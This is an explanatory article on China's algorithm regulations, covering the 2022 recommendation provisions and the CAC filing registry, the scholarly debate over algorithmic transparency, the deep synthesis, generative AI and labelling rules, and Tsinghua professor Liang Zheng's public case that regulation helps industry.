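# Liang Zheng on China's algorithm regulations and the algorithm filing system

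## Liang Zheng and the platform problems that led to China's algorithm rules

China regulates the algorithms behind its apps and websites through a series of rules, each covering one use of the technology. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, leads this work. Its recommendation provisions, in force since 1 March 2022, cover the software that ranks news, goods and delivery orders. Its deep synthesis provisions took effect on 10 January 2023 and cover what Chinese law calls "deep synthesis", the use of algorithms to generate or edit text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Both require some companies to file information about their algorithms with the CAC, which publishes a small part of it in an online registry.

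Liang Zheng (梁正, surname Liang) is a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing who comments publicly on how China regulates AI.

### Liang's career and position

Liang Zheng works in Tsinghua University's School of Public Policy and Management and is vice dean of the Institute for AI International Governance, according to his official university profile, *LIANG Zheng*. He is also deputy director of the university's China Institute for Science and Technology Policy. By March 2024 he also directed a research centre on AI governance, according to the list of posts printed with *中国在人工智能监管领域的探索与实践* (2024), an interview with CGTN, the international arm of China's state broadcaster. He was still vice dean in April 2026, when he led a delegation to a robotics company, Tsinghua University reported.

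Liang trained as an economist. According to an older Tsinghua University profile, *Liang Zheng*, he received his doctorate from Nankai University in 2003, became a postdoctoral researcher at Tsinghua the same year and began teaching there in 2006. His research subjects at the time were innovation policy, intellectual property, technical standards and the spread of corporate research across borders. Only the later profile mentions the governance of emerging technology. Several computer scientists publish under the same romanised name, and their papers on machine learning are not his.

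None of these posts gives Liang any power over companies. He works close to government, having carried out research for ministries and represented China at meetings of the OECD's science policy committee. But he does not speak for the CAC, and his interpretations of rules are not binding. In the CGTN interview he said that China may lead the world in the number of people who use digital tools, and may therefore encounter many problems first. He was talking about AI in general, but the remark also fits the platform economy well, since the complaints behind the algorithm rules came from services that hundreds of millions of people were already using.

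### What a recommendation algorithm does

A platform is an online service that connects separate groups of people, such as readers with writers, shoppers with shops, or diners with restaurants and couriers. It holds far more items than anyone could look through, so a recommendation algorithm selects the few that appear on a screen. The software records what a user does and uses that record, along with the behaviour of similar users, to estimate how likely the user is to click on, watch or buy each item. It then sorts the items by that estimate, shows the top ones and uses the user's reaction to make the next estimates.

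According to Helen Toner of Georgetown University, the signals that matter on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, include which videos a person watches and for how long, which accounts they follow and which links they click. Her comments appeared in DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), a collection from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. Interest tags that a user could read and edit are only a small part of the calculation. This makes transparency difficult, because a company could show users every tag and still leave most of the ranking unexplained.

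The company chooses what the software should maximise, whether viewing time, sales or delivery speed, and users see only the outcome. Sellers' income depends on that outcome, since a shop that slips down the search results loses customers and may never learn why. In *网络平台的公共性及其实现*, the legal scholar 刘 calls this a form of private power. It has public uses, because a platform that polices its sellers does work that government agencies cannot do themselves, but the platform can also abuse it. *人工智能时代平台算法滥用行为及其反垄断规制* (付, 2025) describes one such abuse, self-preferencing, in which a platform pushes its own goods ahead of other sellers' to win more search traffic.

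The software assigns couriers their orders, sets their deadlines and calculates their pay. The CAC classes this as "recommendation", a broader use of the word than is usual in English. Its August 2021 draft, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), applies the term to five kinds of algorithm: those that generate or synthesise content, personalise it, rank and select it, filter searches, or dispatch and make decisions.

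### News feeds

The earliest official complaint was about news. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reconstructed the history in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) from state media, company announcements and conversations with people who advised on the drafting. His account begins with Toutiao, a news app that ByteDance launched in 2012 and that was China's most popular by 2016. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that the app simply matched people with what interested them, should not teach them values and needed no editor-in-chief. Within days the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's flagship newspaper, responded that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more.

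Pressure grew over the next sixteen months. In September 2017 the newspaper's website ran three articles on consecutive days criticizing recommendation algorithms for spreading vulgar content, shutting readers in an "information cocoon" and harming creators. That December the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers, and two days later the app replaced its default social news feed with a channel that promoted the party's narratives. In January 2018 ByteDance also held an event on making algorithms transparent, where a senior engineer explained how the app worked. In April the CAC still ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app, which people used for sharing jokes.

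Some of the charges were justified. Misleading medical advertisements were dangerous, and an employee of a rival app told Sheehan that its team added sexual content to feeds whenever user numbers fell. Sheehan still thinks the main motive was control over what people read. In older media, the party could always hold a person responsible for giving a story prominence, but Toutiao used software to make that choice. If Sheehan is right, accountability was part of Chinese algorithm regulation from the start, but platforms had to answer to the party for content well before they had to answer to users for unfair treatment.

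### Prices

Consumers had a different grievance, known in Chinese as *dashuju shashu* (大数据杀熟), roughly "using big data to fleece regulars". In *Big Data Swindling*, Chen defines it as charging existing customers more for the same goods or services, and reports it in online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing, and flight and hotel booking.

Suspected cases of the practice are hard to prove. In early 2021, a team under Sun Jinyun, a professor at Fudan University, spent 50,000 yuan on taxi-app rides in five cities and collected more than 800 samples. 谭 recounts in *网络消费不讲规矩 会给内循环添堵* that iPhone owners were more likely to be picked up by more expensive classes of car, as were owners of more expensive phones among the other users. The result caused an outcry. However, it concerns the class of car and does not by itself establish that two passengers paid different prices for the same ride.

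It is extremely rare for customers to win lawsuits over unfair pricing by platforms, according to 温 and 朱's *从消费者权到个人信息保护* (2025). 环球网's *遇到“大数据杀熟”,你应当怎样维权?* (2021) describes a customer in Hunan province who ordered a sandwich and a drink through a delivery app on 19 July 2018 and paid a delivery fee of 4.1 yuan. Thirteen minutes later, another user ordered the same meal from the same shop to the same room and paid 3.1 yuan. The court rejected the customer's claim because the orders came at different times, the platform was free to adjust its fees to demand, and the customer had the burden of proving price fraud. The customer could not see how the platform set the fee. A court in Zhejiang province did side with a customer in 2021, after the travel site Ctrip charged a "diamond member" twice a hotel's actual room rate, according to HKU Business School's *算法孿生*.

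Economists and competition lawyers disagree about how far the state should go in restricting personalised pricing. 焦 (2025), in *算法个性化定价的反垄断法立场与分析路径*, points out that personalised prices let a seller charge more to people who would pay more, but can also make the product affordable to people who could not pay a uniform price, which may increase sales. 焦 therefore wants antitrust authorities to judge case by case, and consumer law to provide transparency and a way to opt out. HKU Business School adds that enforcing completely equal prices can backfire by encouraging tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high without agreeing to. The August 2021 draft left room for such arguments because it prohibited only "unreasonable" differences in treatment, not personalised pricing as such.

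By then several remedies were already in place or on the way. The Ministry of Culture and Tourism had restricted discriminatory pricing on travel sites from October 2020. Ten platforms, including JD.com and Meituan, signed a pledge against it in April 2021, and Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force from November 2021, addressed it directly. These steps did not end the complaint, and *Regulators clamp down on platform misdeeds* (Cheng, 2026) reported that two regulators issued new measures against the practice in January 2026.

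### Delivery times

The algorithms used in food delivery raised concerns about physical safety. China had about six million delivery drivers by 2020, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, together held 98 percent of the market. Both used machine learning to assign orders, choose routes, and set deadlines and pay, and competition shortened the deadlines. Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) reports that the average delivery in 2019 took ten minutes less than three years earlier. It also reports 117 traffic accidents involving parcel or food couriers in Shanghai in 2017, with nine deaths and 134 injuries. Those figures cover only one city and don't show how much algorithms contributed to the accidents, as opposed to heavy traffic or careless riding.

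In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", a long investigation that drew on years of fieldwork by Chinese sociologists. It described couriers running red lights and riding against traffic to meet deadlines set by software, and it spread across social media at once. Ele.me responded by adding a button that let customers wait five more minutes, and Meituan introduced eight minutes of flexible time. Many commentators objected that this moved the burden onto customers.

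On 7 July 2021 the State Council, China's cabinet, called on delivery platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and determine pay. Later that month seven agencies told platforms to set delivery times by a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm". Advisers on the recommendation provisions told Sheehan that the CAC included workers in them because of the *Renwu* article and the anger it caused. However, police often detained the leaders of couriers' strikes.

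### From self-regulation to draft rules

The CAC had first tried to work through industry. In early 2019 it asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose members include companies, universities and state bodies, to form a technical committee on AI and online content. The committee drafted a pledge for companies to sign and technical requirements for news recommendation. In December 2019 the CAC issued general rules on online content that required platforms to promote "positive" material and to intervene manually in lists of trending topics. The rules also required platforms to respect users' right to choose, but did not define what that involved.

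Pressure from the party's leaders increased in December 2020, when a five-year plan for legislation from the Central Committee named recommendation algorithms and deepfakes among the matters that needed law. A wider campaign to discipline the big platforms began the same month, so the algorithm rules developed alongside other measures against the same companies. *平台经济下的垄断与治理* (李, 刘 and 冯, 2022) traces the campaign from a call by the party's leaders to curb the "disorderly expansion of capital", through antitrust guidelines for platforms in February 2021, to a new national antitrust bureau that November.

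The CAC published its draft on algorithmic recommendation on 27 August 2021 and took comments until 26 September. Its thirty articles dealt with all three grievances and proposed a filing system. The draft applied only to internet information services and, as Rogier Creemers of Leiden University noted in DigiChina's collection, did not address government bodies' use of algorithms.

Scholars have a recognised role in this process. The CAC knows content control well but has less expertise in the law and technology of AI. According to Sheehan, it may consult more than a hundred experts on one regulation and ask some of them to write parts of it. The experts' names are not always made public. Liang's official profile lists expert groups on innovation surveys and on innovation talks between China and the United States, but no role in drafting the CAC's rules.

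Before the final recommendation provisions appeared in December, the CAC and eight other party and government departments issued the Guiding Opinions on algorithm governance, which set out high-level principles. Agencies and companies can learn from such a document where policy is heading, but it creates no fines, so enforceable duties had to come from the provisions.

### The rank of a departmental rule

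The recommendation provisions are a departmental rule, the third level of Chinese national legislation. Laws passed by the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee rank highest, followed by administrative regulations from the State Council and then departmental rules from ministries and agencies such as the CAC. Article 1 of the August draft cites the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as its basis, and under Article 2 any contrary provision in a law or administrative regulation prevails.

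The rules' legal rank also limits the fines they can set. The draft allowed fines of 5,000 to 30,000 yuan, and only if a company refused to correct a breach or the circumstances were serious. Creemers put the maximum at about $4,600 and traced it to a 1996 cap on the fines ministries may impose for business-related breaches of their own rules. That amount is trivial for a company with billions in turnover. Creemers expected the fines to rise because the legislature had recently revised the Administrative Punishment Law.

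The draft had two ways around its limit on fines. The CAC could suspend a service's "information updates", which would hurt a news or video app far more than the fine. Under Article 28, other laws and regulations would determine the penalties for breaching the articles on minors, workers and prices. The three-week block on Toutiao in 2018 had already given companies reason to fear the CAC, more than three years before it had a dedicated algorithm rule to enforce.

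## The 2022 recommendation rules and the opening of the algorithm registry

The CAC adopted the final recommendation provisions on 16 November 2021 and issued them on 31 December. The ministries responsible for industry and for the police also signed them, as did the State Administration for Market Regulation, the competition regulator. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), an English translation with notes, lists the main changes from the August draft. The final text forbids algorithms that generate fake news, requires companies to consider the needs of older users, and stops platforms from using algorithms to obstruct competitors. It also drops the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased" user tags, and Article 10 now bars only tags made from unlawful or harmful keywords.

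The provisions cover the same five kinds of algorithm as the draft, including those that generate content and those that dispatch couriers' orders. The list ends with "and other such", so it is open to additions.

### What companies must do

Article 7 gives the provider "primary responsibility for algorithmic security". The company must review how its algorithms work, carry out ethics reviews, protect personal data, prepare for security incidents and employ enough specialists for the size of its service. Under Article 8 it must also regularly check its models, data and results, and it may not build models that lead users into addiction or overspending. A company can therefore no longer answer a complaint by saying that the software made the choice, as Toutiao's founder nearly did in 2016.

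Articles 16 and 17 cover what users can see and change. Article 16 requires a provider to tell users clearly that it is using a recommendation algorithm and to publish the algorithm's basic principles, purposes and main operating mechanisms "in a suitable manner", which leaves the company to decide what is suitable. Article 17 lets users delete the tags that describe them. It also requires the provider to offer either a switch that turns recommendation off or a version of the service that does not use personal characteristics. *算法推荐终于可关闭,中国规定开世界先河*, a Chinese commentary on the new rules, welcomed the off switch as a world first, but a provider that chooses the second option does not have to offer one. Its users still get a feed that an algorithm has ranked, for example by overall popularity. When an algorithm has a major effect on a user's rights and interests, Article 17 also requires the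 provider to explain itself and to bear liability under the law.

Article 21 addresses the complaint about prices by barring companies from using a customer's preferences or buying habits to set unreasonably different prices or other terms. The final provisions keep the word "unreasonable" from the draft but do not define it. Article 20 requires companies to protect the pay and rest of couriers and other platform workers, and to improve the algorithms that assign orders, calculate pay, set working hours and determine rewards and penalties. It sets no minimum delivery time or pay floor.

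Much of the text concerns content. Article 6 requires providers to uphold "mainstream value orientations", and Article 11 requires them to display material that reflects these values on front pages, trending lists and pop-up windows, and to have a mechanism for manual intervention. Article 14 forbids them to manipulate trending lists or search rankings to influence public opinion. Articles 11 and 14 are compatible only if promoting official values does not count as influencing opinion, so in practice a platform may use its trending list to favour the state's message but not its own.

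The table sorts the main duties by what they serve and shows where the penalty comes from.

| Duty | Articles | Mainly serves | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security systems, staff, regular checks | 7, 8 | Accountability | Fine under the provisions |
| Notice to users, published principles | 16 | Transparency | Fine under the provisions |
| Opt-out, deletion of tags, explanation of major effects | 17 | User choice, accountability | Fine under the provisions |
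| Complaints channel | 22 | Accountability | Fine under the provisions |
| Filing, display of the filing number | 24, 26 | Transparency, accountability | Fine under the provisions |
| Clearer ranking rules (encouraged only) | 12 | Transparency | None |
| Fair treatment of workers and customers | 20, 21 | Accountability | Other laws |
| Promotion of mainstream values, news licence | 6, 11, 13 | Control of information | Other laws |
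| Limits on user tags and on manipulated rankings | 10, 14 | Control of information | Fine under the provisions |

Under Article 31, the authorities first issue a warning or public criticism and order the company to correct the breach. Only if the company refuses or the circumstances are serious do they suspend the service's information updates and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum in the draft was 30,000. Where a law or administrative regulation already sets a penalty, that penalty applies instead. The provisions set no fine of their own for breaches involving prices and workers, the two matters that had caused the most public anger, so the outcome in those cases depends on laws such as the Personal Information Protection Law.

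### How filing works

Filing applies only to recommendation services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", roughly those that can shape what the public thinks or bring people together to act. The provisions do not define the phrase, so the CAC has discretion over which services are covered.

A provider that meets the test must file within ten working days of starting the service. The official Chinese text has the same wording, so the duty begins after launch, and Article 24 does not make a company wait for permission. News services, however, must hold a licence under Article 13. Article 27 separately requires providers that must file to carry out a security assessment under other state rules, but sets no deadline.

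The provider submits its name, the form of the service, the algorithm's type and field of use, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. The online filing system opened on 1 March 2022, the day the provisions took effect. According to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022), companies use the site to enter information and follow their application, and the public can look up filings.

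The national or provincial office of the CAC then has thirty working days to respond. Under Article 25, it must accept a complete filing, issue a number and publish the entry. It must refuse an incomplete filing and explain why. The article does not let the office reject a complete filing because the algorithm is unfair or dangerous. A company that files on the last permitted day could run its service for eight working weeks before it receives a number, without breaking the filing rule.

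After that, the company displays the number in its app or on its website, with a link to the published entry. It has ten working days to report changes and twenty to cancel the filing if the service closes. If it obtained the number by hiding facts or submitting false materials, the CAC can revoke the filing and, in serious cases, suspend updates and impose a fine.

Article 28 lets the CAC and the other agencies assess and inspect an algorithm, set a deadline for correcting problems, and require the company to provide technical help and data. Providers must keep network logs for this purpose. Officials learn from filings which algorithms exist and who runs them, and could find out how an algorithm behaves when they inspect it.

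### The first thirty entries

The CAC published the registry's first thirty entries in August 2022, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) compared these public entries with the screenshots in the registry's user manual for companies. Most entries filled a single page, with short answers under six headings such as "Algorithm Fundamentals" and "Algorithm Operating Mechanism".

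Their example is the "hot search" list on Weibo, a microblogging platform, which shows users what other people are supposedly talking about. Weibo's entry gives the calculation as:

score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

Suppose one topic scores 50, 30 and 20 on the three kinds of popularity and has a coefficient of 1.2, for a total of 120. A second topic scores 60, 40 and 30 but has a coefficient of 0.9, so its total is only 117 and it ranks lower. In this invented example the coefficient reverses the ranking, yet the formula leaves out how Weibo sets it. The formula also leaves out how Weibo measures popularity and when staff intervene, although Article 11 requires a mechanism for them to do so. Sheehan and Du remark that someone who knew nothing about this particular algorithm could have guessed the description.

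The manual calls for much more information from companies. It has fields for the name and source of every dataset used to train the model, whether open-source or built by the company, and for whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal information. Companies must also upload their security self-assessment as a PDF. The manual mentions sections on "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism" but doesn't show them. None of this information is made public. Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies give the government the algorithms themselves or their code, though some observers had assumed that filing would involve this.

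Companies may not have to fill in all these fields. An Jincheng (2023), in *算法透明层次论* ("A layered theory of algorithmic transparency"), reports registering an account and logging in to the filing system. The company's details and the basic information about the algorithm were compulsory. The form labelled the fields for the model, the training datasets and their sources "optional", and leaving them blank did not affect the filing. Sheehan and Du had treated the datasets as a requirement, but An's account is better evidence on this point because An used the live form, while they worked from pictures of it. An's account also fits Article 24, which does not mention training data. The self-assessment is on the basic information page, so the two accounts do not conflict there.

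The regulator may therefore know less about some algorithms than the manual suggests. Its knowledge also depends on how thorough the self-assessments are. Sheehan and Du could not tell whether these reports were cursory or detailed, or even how the CAC defined security. Some of the registered algorithms find and remove illegal content, which suggests that control of speech may be part of that definition. Limited technical expertise also constrained the CAC. At one meeting Sheehan and Du cite, ByteDance's staff had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their technology to CAC officials.

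Sheehan and Du still think the registry was a sensible start, because it gave officials a basic picture of the most influential algorithms and helped them work out what to ask for next. They compare it with model cards, the short documents in which some AI developers describe a model's uses and limits. Model cards often include whether a model works equally well for different groups of people, and they are written for outsiders as well as experts. The Chinese registry concentrates on security and leaves the judgement to the government. People who suspect an algorithm treats them unfairly will find little in its public entry to help them check.

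### Shen's case against transparency

Chinese legal scholars were debating the value of such disclosure before the registry existed. Their arguments are more detailed than Liang's public comments on regulation, which are mostly general. Shen Weiwei (2019), in *算法透明原则的迷思* ("The myth of the algorithmic transparency principle"), argues that advance disclosure is usually neither feasible nor necessary, and that the law should focus on holding people responsible afterwards. Shen defines transparency narrowly, as a duty to disclose an algorithm's source code, input data and outputs.

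Shen thinks disclosure is often not feasible because it conflicts with national security, public order or private rights. If an airport revealed how its software picks passengers for extra searches, terrorists could work out how to avoid selection. Google once published the criteria behind its PageRank search algorithm, and junk websites used them to rank higher. Google then became more secretive, and its users got better results. Companies can also invoke trade secrets, and the data may contain other people's private information.

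Shen also objects that people may learn little from what a company discloses. Judges and ordinary users cannot read code. Large systems consist of many parts that interact unpredictably, and a machine-learning system that keeps updating itself may have changed by the time anyone examines it. A company can also bury the important facts under irrelevant material. Even experts with full access to the code may miss a serious flaw. Heartbleed, a security flaw in open-source software, went unnoticed for two years although the code was public.

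Shen finds a better model in how American courts treated file-sharing software, which people used to copy music and films illegally. The courts at first paid attention to whether a network had a central server. Later they asked whether the company had contributed to its users' infringement, which they could answer without settling the technical question. Shen wants regulators to take the same approach to algorithms and look at the harm, the people responsible and the relationships that the technology has changed. Transparency would keep a supporting role, which Shen compares to Dr Watson's in Sherlock Holmes's cases.

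Much of the first objection does not apply to the 2022 provisions, which do not require companies to publish source code or user data. Article 29 also requires officials to keep confidential the trade secrets and personal information they learn during inspections. Weibo's formula is so vague that junk websites could hardly exploit it. The second objection is more damaging, because readers of the entry cannot detect a manipulated ranking from such a vague formula.

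However, accountability after the fact has its own weakness, because nobody can assign responsibility for an algorithm without first obtaining information about it. The customer in Hunan who sued over a delivery fee lost partly because the burden of proof fell on the customer, who could not see how the platform set the fee. A court could shift that burden or order the platform to explain the fee, but somebody would still have to obtain the information.

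### An's layered reply

An, who like Shen teaches at the China University of Political Science and Law, argues that transparency has value of its own, beyond supplying evidence and helping engineers improve their systems, which other tools could also do. People who understand roughly how a system judges them can adapt to it, make informed choices and trust it for good reasons, and this protects their freedom and dignity. A borrower whom a bank's algorithm rejects without explanation can do none of this. The prospect of exposure also restrains the companies that control algorithms.

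An's main example of that restraint is Meituan. An writes that it would have been hard to establish the company's legal liability for the pressure on its couriers, but that Meituan disclosed and improved its delivery-time algorithm to protect its public image. The case shows that publicity can change a company's behavior, but it supports An's argument less than it appears to. Meituan was responding to a magazine investigation and a public outcry, not to a disclosure rule, and seven government agencies intervened the following year.

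An distinguishes explanations of how a whole model works, which suit regulators and auditors, from explanations of why a person received a particular result. Some models are simple enough to understand directly, such as linear regression, which Chinese pupils learn at secondary school. For complex models, engineers can use counterfactual explanation, in which they change one detail of a rejected credit card application and run it again to see whether the result changes. If a slightly higher income turns a refusal into an approval, the applicant learns that income affected the decision without having to see any code.

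This is a good reply to Shen's point that users cannot read code. It is less convincing for machine learning, because An concedes that these methods only approximate what a deep neural network does. Sheehan and Du also doubt whether research on interpreting these networks will ever become reliable enough for regulators.

An's last step is to match the strength of each rule to its purpose:

- Publishing source code and choosing simpler models should be voluntary, although a company that declines should give its reasons. On source code, An and Shen largely agree.
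- Filing, audits and individual explanations should follow a compulsory procedure with flexible content. A company could refuse to explain its whole model, but it should normally answer a user who asks "why did I get this result?"
- Telling people that an algorithm is making a decision should be a strict duty, since it requires no difficult technology.

The optional fields in the filing system fit this scheme. An defends them by arguing that models differ too much for a uniform form, but a company with something to hide can also leave them blank. Article 12 fits the scheme too. The Guiding Opinions of September 2021 and the August draft had made transparency compulsory, but the final article only "encourages" providers to make their ranking rules clearer. An reads the change as a sign that the drafters had doubts, but agrees that this duty should be voluntary, because the law should not favour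 one technology over another.

An considers the penalties too weak for the strict duty to notify users in Article 16 and proposes two remedies. If a government body uses an algorithm without telling the person affected, that person should be able to have the resulting decision annulled. Customers should be able to sue a company that fails to warn them about an algorithm's dangers, as they would over a defective product, with punitive damages if the company knew of the risk. The recommendation provisions do not cover government bodies' use of algorithms, but An argues that existing administrative and consumer law provides a basis for both remedies.

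## The 2023 deep synthesis rules and Liang's case that regulation helps industry

An defends a strict duty to tell people when an algorithm is being used. That duty is also central to the deep synthesis provisions, which apply it to content that algorithms generate, so a face-swapped video or a cloned voice may have to carry a label. The CAC and the ministries responsible for industry and the police issued the rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

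The original worry was deepfakes, convincing fake images and recordings of real people. According to Sheehan (2023) in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, the technology company Tencent popularised "deep synthesis" as a more innocuous term. The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) cover much more than fake videos, listing six kinds of technology, including question-and-answer software, music generators and tools for building three-dimensional scenes. They place duties on service providers, which offer these tools, on the "technical supporters" that supply the underlying technology, and on users.

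### One synthetic video, from supplier to viewer

Suppose a company trains a face-swapping model and sells access to it. Another company uses the model to build a phone app. A user of the app puts a singer's face on a dancer's body and posts the clip on a video platform.

The model supplier is a technical supporter. Under Articles 14 and 15, it must keep its training data secure, follow privacy law if the data include personal information, and regularly check how its algorithm works. Because the tool edits faces, the supplier must also carry out a security assessment or hire a professional body to do it. Article 19 extends algorithm filing to suppliers, companies the public may never have heard of. In the official Chinese text, providers with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity must file under the recommendation provisions, and technical supporters must file "with reference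 to" (参照) that rule. This wording leaves open whether suppliers must file only if they meet the same test.

The app company has most of the duties. Before it lets the user publish anything, it must confirm the user's real identity, for example through a mobile phone or identity card number. It must screen the material the user uploads and the finished video, by software or by hand, and keep logs. It must act on any illegal content it finds and report it to the authorities. Article 16 requires a label that does not interfere with use of the video, which in practice means a hidden one. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label when the result could confuse or mislead the public, as a realistic face swap could. App stores must check the app's filing and security assessment, and refuse or remove the app if it breaks the rules.

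The consent rule is the weakest safeguard. Article 14 requires the supplier and the app company to prompt the user to inform the singer and get separate consent, but neither company has to check that the user did so. A user who ignores the prompt can still make the video, and the singer may learn of it only after it spreads. The user must not make fake news or other unlawful content and must not remove the labels. The app company can respond to violations by issuing warnings, restricting the account or closing it.

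The video platform has the fewest duties under these provisions. Unless it also offers deep synthesis tools, it is not a deep synthesis provider, and its responsibilities come from general rules on online content. The 2023 provisions therefore did little to ensure that viewers would see a warning when a video carried a hidden label.

If the video causes harm, Article 22 refers the authorities to other laws for the penalty and sets no fine of its own. If the authorities find a large security risk, Article 21 lets them order the app company or the supplier to suspend updates or new registrations. It is less certain how far the app company is responsible for what a dishonest user does. Article 7 gives the company "primary responsibility" for information security, but Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*,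 point out that regulators have never properly explained this concept in content regulation. Some scholars interpret it as strict liability, or liability without fault.

The singer's best remedy is probably a lawsuit under general law. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, reports that the Beijing Internet Court treated facial information in face-swapping apps as protected personal information. Courts also found that unauthorised voice cloning infringed a person's rights in their voice, in cases the Supreme People's Court published as examples.

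### Generative AI and the new labelling rules

The CAC soon judged these rules insufficient for chatbots and published a draft on generative AI in April 2023. The final version, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect on 15 August. Article 12 requires providers to label images, video and other output under the existing deep synthesis provisions, and Article 17 extends the existing algorithm filing requirement to generative AI services that meet the public opinion test. According to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, large models also go through a separate registration in which the authorities test them directly.

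The bigger change was in liability. Chinese law had usually held a technical service provider liable for someone else's unlawful content only if it knew or should have known about it. Article 9 makes a generative AI provider responsible as the producer of the content, which Zou and Zhang describe as a first in Chinese regulation. They report criticism that companies now have the duties of both a publisher and a platform. They respond that a company shapes the output when it trains the model, so it should bear some responsibility for it.

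Officials also relaxed parts of the draft. The draft would have required every provider to apply for a security assessment before opening to the public, but the final text requires this only of services that meet the public opinion test (Library of Congress, 2023). The final measures also exempt research and products that companies do not offer to the public.

Labels still did not stop convincing fakes. While the 2023 rules were in force, someone imitated the voice of Lei Jun, founder of the phone maker Xiaomi, in videos that complained about traffic jams and included vulgar insults. According to Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, the videos were viewed more than 120 million times.

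New labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, deal with the journey from app to viewer. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) specify where visible labels go in text, audio, images and video. The hidden label must sit in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it, and identify the provider and the piece of content. Platforms now have to look for that label when someone posts a file:

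- If the metadata identify the file as synthetic, the platform tells viewers that it is.
- If the hidden label is missing but the user declares that the content is synthetic, the platform warns that it may be.
- If the user declares nothing but the platform detects signs of AI generation, it marks the content as suspected synthetic.

In the singer's case, the platform would no longer depend entirely on the user's honesty. But a screen recording creates a new file without the original metadata, and the measures encourage but don't require digital watermarks, which are part of the image or sound itself. Article 9 also lets a provider supply a video without a visible label if the user requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep the logs for at least six months. The logs help investigators trace a fake, but millions of people may have watched it by then.

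### Liang's argument in the CGTN interview

Liang made the case for regulation in a March 2024 interview with CGTN, which Guo (2024) wrote up in *Tech Talk*. CGTN is state media and has little reason to challenge a defence of Chinese policy. Liang acknowledged companies' complaints that they were already developing slowly and that rules would slow them further. He replied that development without a "red line" is riskier for the industry itself, and that regulations and standards help it "develop better".

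Liang also gave a reason to restrict large AI models in particular. He called their internal workings a "black box" because science cannot yet explain their emergent abilities, the skills that large models develop without anyone programming them. He saw an "uncontrollable risk" that such a system might act against people. He compared instructing an intelligence different from our own to telling a monkey what to do. People cannot communicate with a monkey, he said, so they can only put it in a zoo or restrict it by force.

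Liang did not say where the red line should lie or which standards he meant. In the article, the reporter, not Liang, mentions labelling under the deep synthesis and generative AI rules. Liang came closest to commenting on a specific rule in August 2023, when he told *Science and Technology Daily* that the generative AI measures reflected a change in governance. Gong (2023), in *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance*, paraphrases him as saying that regulators were adopting a more flexible method for a technology with unpredictable effects.

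He argues that clear rules may reduce the risks of doing business and that restrictions may reduce the harm AI causes. These claims need separate tests because a rule can do one without the other.

### Do the rules make business less risky?

Since the 2018 block on Toutiao, Chinese companies have had good reason to want predictable rules, because knowing the limits in advance lets them plan. The law professor Zhang adds in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the erratic crackdown on technology firms between 2020 and 2022 frightened investors. Zhang thinks the later AI rules reassured the industry, but for a different reason from Liang's. In Zhang's account, they showed that the state wanted AI to grow and would regulate it leniently. The softening of the 2023 draft supports Zhang's view that companies benefited because the restrictions were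 mild.

Liang's point about standards has better support. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a Chinese practice of writing general requirements into regulations and leaving definitions and methods of compliance to technical standards. For example, the 2023 rules required a "conspicuous" label in a "reasonable" position, and app developers had to work out what those words meant. Zou and Zhang note that the rules did not define public confusion either. The 2025 labelling measures came with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI Generated Content* (2025). Developers can now look up how to make the label, although the 2023 article still determines which services need a visible one.

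Content duties are much harder to turn into a specification. The deep synthesis provisions require services to follow the "correct political direction" and forbid uses that harm the nation's image. A company cannot know in advance everything an official might count as a breach, and a generative model may produce something its developers did not anticipate. Ensafi (2026) finds that alignment training, which teaches a model how to respond, is too unreliable to satisfy China's strictly enforced controls, and documents outright blocking in Chinese chatbot services. A red line is less useful to a company that cannot tell exactly where it is or guarantee that its product will not cross it.

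The AI developer Zhipu warned investors about that problem when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. It said that complying with half a dozen or more AI-related regulations was a substantial burden and that regulators might not always find it compliant, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprint from *The New York Times*. Zhipu may not have expected to be punished, since companies have an incentive to list every conceivable danger in such documents, but the warning shows that a leading developer still considered regulation itself a business risk more than two years after the generative AI measures took effect.

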